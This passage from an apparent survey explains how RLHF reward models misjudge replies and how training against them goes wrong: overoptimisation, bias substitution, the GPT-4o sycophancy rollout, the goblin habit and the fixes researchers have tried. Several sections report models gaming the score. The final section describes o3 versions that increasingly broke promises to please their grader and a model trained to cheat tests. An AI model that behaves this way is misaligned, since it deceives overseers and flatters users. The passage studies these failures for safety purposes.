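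Scalar reward models can similarly mistake politeness for quality. Sun, Yu and colleagues added small marks of politeness to the rejected replies in a test set, which reduced a Skywork reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. These replies were worse than the chosen ones but not necessarily harmful. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained a model on medical pairs in which the politer reply was the chosen one. It then scored harmful medical advice above sound advice in 22% of test pairs, compared with 2% for advice about relationships.

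### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues correct some of these biases without retraining the reward model. They collect texts that differ only in the cue, such as hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and record the final hidden state h for each. The average difference between the two groups, scaled to a length of 1, gives the cue's direction p. They then subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along p:

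new h = h − α (p · h) p

Here α sets the strength of the correction and is normally 1. Because the score is w · h + b, the correction changes it as follows:

new score = old score − α (p · h)(w · p)

The term p · h measures how much of the cue the reply contains, and w · p is the weight that the scalar head gives to the cue. Suppose a hedging direction has a weight of −0.5. A hedged correct answer scores 1.0 and has a hedging strength of 4, while a confident wrong answer scores 1.6 and has a strength of 1. With α = 1, the correction raises the first score to 3.0 and the second to 2.1, which puts the correct answer ahead. (These figures are invented.)

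The method reduced the biases for length and hedging in all five models, and in three of them it also reduced the bias for an answer's position in a list of options. Removing the directions for all three biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to a maths problem, removing the length direction raised the share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8%.

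The correction also removes any useful information a direction carries. Removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Applying the correction at half strength left the second model's correlation at 0.35. For agreement, the researchers found no way to make a model agree less with wrong users without making it agree less with right ones or causing some other loss. One would expect this if reward models learn to reward agreement mainly from cases where the user is right. Sensitivity to a particular model's style also appears too entangled with content for a simple correction.

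### Editing sparse features

Sun, Yu and colleagues tried a cruder form of subtraction on formatting and got much worse results. At several layers of the network, they subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain replies from every reply, including plain ones. The later layers then had to process hidden states unlike those in training. Average accuracy on RM-Bench fell from about 70% to between 48% and 60%, close to chance. By contrast, Fein and colleagues remove only as much of a cue as each reply contains, and only from the final hidden state.

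Their preferred method, SteerRM, uses sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Llama. They compared 500 formatted replies with plain versions of the same text and looked for features that responded strongly and consistently to formatting. Most were in the second to fourth layers, where the network mainly represents surface details of the text. They set ten of these features to zero and used the autoencoder to rebuild the hidden state.

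| Formatting of the two answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer better formatted | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Both the same | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Incorrect answer better formatted | 46.2% | 53.5% |

Accuracy fell where formatting had favoured the correct answer and rose where formatting had misled the models, as expected when a shortcut weakens. The gap between the top and bottom rows shrank from 42 points to 30, so most of the bias remained. Accuracy on safety pairs fell by less than one point on average. The method also restored the accuracy that one model had lost when the rejected replies were polite.

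Features found in one reward model do not always suit another. Applying features from the Skywork model to another model, Tulu, raised Tulu's accuracy on misleadingly formatted pairs from 34% to 62%. But its accuracy on pairs where the correct answer was better formatted dropped from 92% to 54%, and its overall average fell by 6.5 points.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

A developer can also create training pairs that expose a spurious cue. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one reply above another. It tests each reason by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise its score, and removing that behaviour from the higher-scoring reply, which should lower its score. The reasons that pass are then used to train the language model to propose better ones.

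Once they have found a cue that seems unrelated to quality, they take ordinary preference pairs and rewrite the rejected reply to include it, leaving the chosen reply unchanged. If the cue were a confident tone, they would rewrite a vague answer to the code question to sound confident and still label it worse than the reply that names the colon. They discard any pair in which the chosen reply is no longer better, then retrain the reward model with the usual loss. They report less reward hacking afterwards and little loss of general evaluation ability.

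The proposed reasons are unreliable, even after training. Across three reward models, only 38% to 48% changed the score as predicted in both directions. The added pairs may also make the model overcorrect, as in the three-feature example, because the cue is always in the rejected reply. Adding some pairs with the cue in the chosen reply, or in both replies, should reduce this risk.

### Judges that reason before scoring

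A scalar reward model outputs only a score, while a generative judge can write out what is wrong with a reply before giving a verdict, which might help it recognise harm that depends on context. *ShieldVLM* (2025) describes a detector that reasons about both text and images before deciding whether their combination is toxic. Existing detectors did worse on implicit than explicit toxicity, and ShieldVLM was the most accurate on both. But it was also built specifically for this task, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

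*AICompanionBench* (2026) compared 20 language models as judges of conversations with AI companions. A small Qwen model that reasons before answering had the lowest rate of false alarms, flagging 3% of safe conversations, while Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90%. Many of the judges struggled with manipulation and other harms that depend on implied intent. A low rate of false alarms does not prove good judgement, since a judge that never flags anything would have a rate of zero.

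Reasoning will not correct a bias written into the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values and selected 20 that were likely to make a judge favour undue agreement, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained 3-billion-parameter Llama policies on an AI judge's scores, using rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the policies trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest given that the researchers had picked the values to produce it, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. A judge following such a rubric could give a well-argued explanation for preferring the flattering reply.

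### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

Spurious cues are often correlated with each other, so a penalty on one can change how much a policy gains from another. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with the Llama-based Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

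They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the replies as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But the policy became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The policy probably became more confident because hedges add length and reward models already score them lower. With λ = 8, dropping a ten-token hedge reduces the penalty by 0.8 points, in addition to whatever the reward model gives for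 sounding sure. The experiment doesn't show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers may also leave out useful intermediate steps.

A penalty on length might also favour replies that agree with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave in to users.

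An ordinary benchmark can miss all of this because it scores a fixed set of replies, while a policy in training writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by what happens to the policy:

| | Other cues stay the same | Another cue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

They prove that no measurement on a fixed test set can distinguish these four outcomes, even if the testers know the true quality of every reply in it. The proof pairs one corrected reward model with four starting policies. The test results are identical in all four cases, but each policy starts out writing different replies and leads to a different outcome.

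A length correction published by Huang and others reduced the average correlation between length and score across a whole set of replies from 0.32 to 0.04 when applied to five reward models. But among replies to the same prompt, the four newer models ended up favouring shorter ones, and in three of them the bias was stronger than before the correction. Fein and colleagues' method did better, but it too lowered quality for one of the five models.

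Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of bias correction and found that none reported enough evidence to establish a clean success. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select replies or to train a policy briefly, from at least two different starting policies, and then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and agreement in the resulting replies. Even then, developers can rule out the substitution of one cue for another only among the cues they measure.

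## What happens when a language model is trained against the score

Training against the score makes a policy's high-scoring replies more common. Some score highly because they are good and others because the reward model misjudges them, and the score does not distinguish the two. A reward model that is right about nearly all ordinary pairs of replies can still fail as a training target, because training for high scores also finds replies that the model overrates. *Overoptimisation* means training a policy so hard that its score keeps rising while people's approval stalls or falls.

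### How a rare error comes to dominate

Best-of-n sampling shows the problem without any retraining. In an example with invented figures, 40% of a policy's replies to the code question name the missing colon, 59% are vague, and 1% confidently point to the wrong line. The reward model correctly scores the first two kinds at 2 and 0. It scores the confident wrong answer at 5, although that answer should score −1 because it sends the user off to edit a line that works. Given two random replies of different kinds, this reward model ranks the better one higher 96% of the time.

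Among n sampled replies, the wrong answer wins whenever it appears at all. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Replies sampled | Wrong answer wins | Correct answer wins | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 4% | 84% | 1.88 | 1.64 |
| 16 | 15% | 85% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| 64 | 47% | 53% | 3.42 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 92% | 8% | 4.77 | −0.77 |

A little selection helps, because it mostly replaces vague replies with correct ones. Further selection mostly replaces correct replies with the overrated one. The average score rises throughout, so a developer watching only the score would think the replies were steadily improving. Reinforcement learning can go further than sampling, because it changes the policy's weights so that the overrated reply becomes common.

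### The penalty for drifting

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy then learns to maximise

reward = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives reply y, π₀(y | x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a reply 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the reply loses 0.46 points. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting model.

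The policy that maximises this objective has a known form, which Lamparth and colleagues use in their analysis of bias correction:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

In the running example, reply A scores 4.3 points higher than reply B, the insult. Under the formula, that lead multiplies the odds of A over B by about 74 when β = 1 and by about 5,400 when β = 0.5, so the insult becomes rare but never impossible. The formula amplifies scoring errors in the same way. Overrating a reply by 6 points multiplies its odds against a correctly scored reply by about 400 when β = 1 and by about 160,000 when β = 0.5. A weaker drift penalty therefore makes both the reward model's correct judgements and its mistakes affect the policy more.

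In practice the penalty can be tiny. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the policy's reward on average, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

### Testing one reward model with another

The most direct way to detect overoptimisation is to have people compare replies from different stages of training. When Bai and colleagues made some of these comparisons, the improvement that crowdworkers reported did not match what the reward model had predicted. Such comparisons are slow and expensive, so the researchers also devised a cheaper test. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies on the scores of one and used the other only to check the results.

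The reward model used for training and the one held back agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the one used for training gave the policy higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The divergence fits the paper's finding that scores are least reliable among high-scoring replies.

The test can miss errors that both reward models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Both reward models started from language models with the same pretraining data, which *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) identifies as one source of shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. On held-out helpfulness pairs, the accuracy of all 25 typically varied by less than one percentage point.

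The agreement broke down when reward models had to choose among many replies. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked a different best reply out of sixteen more than half the time. Each model's favourites also received clearly lower scores from reward models with a different pretraining run than from those with the same one. This gap persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The preference pairs were enough to make the reward models agree on ordinary replies, but not on the unusual ones that get picked from a larger set.

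### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its "gold" score counted as the truth, and it labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against them, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

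best-of-n: gain = d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − c × ln d)

The constants a and c depend on the method and the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks when d = a/2c and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 replies, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labels improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence.

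Random noise alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in quality is then

gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, quality rises half as fast as the score but never falls. Quality can fall only if there are errors of another kind, such as the rare and very large one in the example above.

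Recent work has tied the height of the peak to the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among replies, and p is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, and the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, letting the model diverge further cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting errors in the score. On this theory, developers should increase the permitted divergence with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

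To test the predicted growth, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons, accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. If the gain in gold score were exactly proportional to this square root, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, since a plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest reward models about equally well. The experiments selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a policy, and a model supplied all the labels.

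The same rise and fall occurs with other kinds of score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical training run that used rubrics, or written criteria, as the source of reward. The training score climbed to 72%, but the policy's score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600 and then declined. In a similar run on science questions, the test score fell 22 points from its peak. Replacing a learned reward model with written criteria therefore does not by itself prevent overoptimisation.

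### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

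In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI focuses its explanation on how it combined rewards. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small example shows how this can happen even if the primary reward does not change. Suppose it scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the reward from user ratings scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the ratings carry a weight of w and the primary reward a weight of 1 − w, the flattering reply wins as soon as w exceeds one third. (The figures are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

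OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped to train the model, so it was poorly suited to revealing a bias in that feedback. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good.

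This is weaker evidence of overoptimisation than a controlled experiment would provide. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company did not report how the primary reward or people's approval changed during training.

### The spread of the goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced its models' new tendency to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors to a single reward. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the assistant, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

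OpenAI compared replies generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score replies with those words higher, though no one had intended it to.

The habit also spread beyond the setting OpenAI had rewarded. During training, the use of creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made the words more frequent, some of the resulting replies became examples for later models to imitate, and those models then used the words more readily. It found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality but still used the words more often.

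In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was learned from human labels, so the case is evidence about training on an imperfect score, but not necessarily about reward models trained on preference pairs. Learned reward models can cause similar habits. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of overoptimisation to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. A habit of vague or needlessly apologetic answers would be harder to notice than creature words, which are easy to search for, and would do more to make a policy unhelpful.

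### Limiting the drift and stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before true quality falls. The drift penalty has much the same effect as stopping early. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point but did not improve its quality at that distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

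Eisenstein and colleagues explain that a drift penalty cannot replace a better reward model because it does not correct the score. It also holds back changes that people would welcome, because it penalises movement away from the starting model whether the score is right or wrong. Even a small divergence can accompany a large, well-targeted change in behaviour. A limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for another, since reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for similar results.

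Deciding when to stop training requires evidence other than the training score, such as human comparisons or a reward model not used in training. One stopping point may not suit every aim. Stopping sooner would have made Bai and colleagues' early policies, which gave stock advice to seek therapy, less overoptimised for harmlessness but even less helpful.

### Labelling what the policy now writes

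New labels can help correct the reward model's errors. Annotators compare replies from the latest policy, including any that exploit the reward model, and developers retrain the reward model on these comparisons. In the earlier example, an annotator would mark the confident wrong answer as worse than the one that names the colon, and the wrong answer's score should fall after retraining.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from newer labels or just from more of them. They trained one policy using 44,000 comparisons from their base set and another using the same number, about a third from the base set and the rest from best-of-n sampling and recent policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the source of the replies mattered as well as the number of labels. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies less varied, the researchers collected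 labels on several versions of the policy at once.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the RLHF cycle four times with a gold model in place of annotators. After the first round, the gold score fell sharply and turned negative once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained with every method tested.

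Restarting each round's policy from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. The policies had only 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 or 160 million, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

Meta has used this cycle in a product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with new annotator preferences and user data added along the way. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased user engagement in week-long trials. To keep the policy from exploiting the reward model, the developers trained it with one that scores each reply separately and also evaluated it with a second that reads two replies together. Both reward models started from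 the same Llama model and learned from preference data, so they could share errors. Engagement is also a different aim from quality. Trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, for example.

Retraining the reward model can make its errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy determines which replies the next reward model learns from, but a standard policy update ignores this influence. The policy can then exploit an error in the reward model and fill the new training data with replies that reinforce it. In small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, and a larger reward model often avoided it.

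Their remedy adds a term to the reward that accounts for a reply's effect on the next reward model. They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter policy, with an AI judge comparing answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, the corrected policy beat the standard one in 63% of comparisons when the correction used the true preferences, and in 55% when a practical version estimated the reward model's errors from its last two updates. Nearly half of the practical version's comparisons were ties. The effect is small, and the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept.

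### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

Suppose three reward models score the confident wrong answer at 8, 0 and 1, and the correct one at 2, 2.2 and 1.8. The averages are 3 and 2, so the wrong answer still ranks first. Using the lowest scores, 0 and 1.8, puts the correct answer first. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from each average also does so, giving about 1.7 and 2.0. Using the lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the reply, whereas a single large error can dominate the average.

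Taking the lowest score makes sense only if the reward models share a zero point, and the usual loss does not set one. Eisenstein and colleagues set it by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Their ensembles of five were more robust than single reward models, and worked best when the members came from different pretraining runs. But policies still exploited errors that all five shared. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained for factual summaries wrote too little. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out, but the policy converges on whatever bias the members share. If every reward model learned from the same labels to favour agreement with the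 user, adding more of them would not remove that bias.

Developers might also use ensembles to choose which replies to label next, picking those on which the members disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which this worked no better than choosing replies at random. Wolf and colleagues found that combining the reward models from successive rounds helped little when the models were small and more when they were larger. Pooling all the labels to train one reward model remained the most reliable approach.

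### Policies that aim at the grader

A policy can also learn to directly pursue the approval of its grader, which can be a reward model or any other process that scores outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

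Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One set described company leaders who value honesty and a grader that rewards completing the task, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

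| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. The run focused on capabilities and had no safety training, so these figures do not show how often a released model would behave this way, or how a policy trained mainly on a preference-based reward model would behave.

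Reward-seeking is hard to remove by improving the score. One policy might avoid insulting the user because people dislike insults, and another because it has learned that the grader marks insults down. Both would answer the code question politely and earn the same reward, so training would not favour the first. They could behave differently when the second policy predicts that no grader is present, or that the grader rewards something else.

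Flaws in the score may make the problem worse. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for reward. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.
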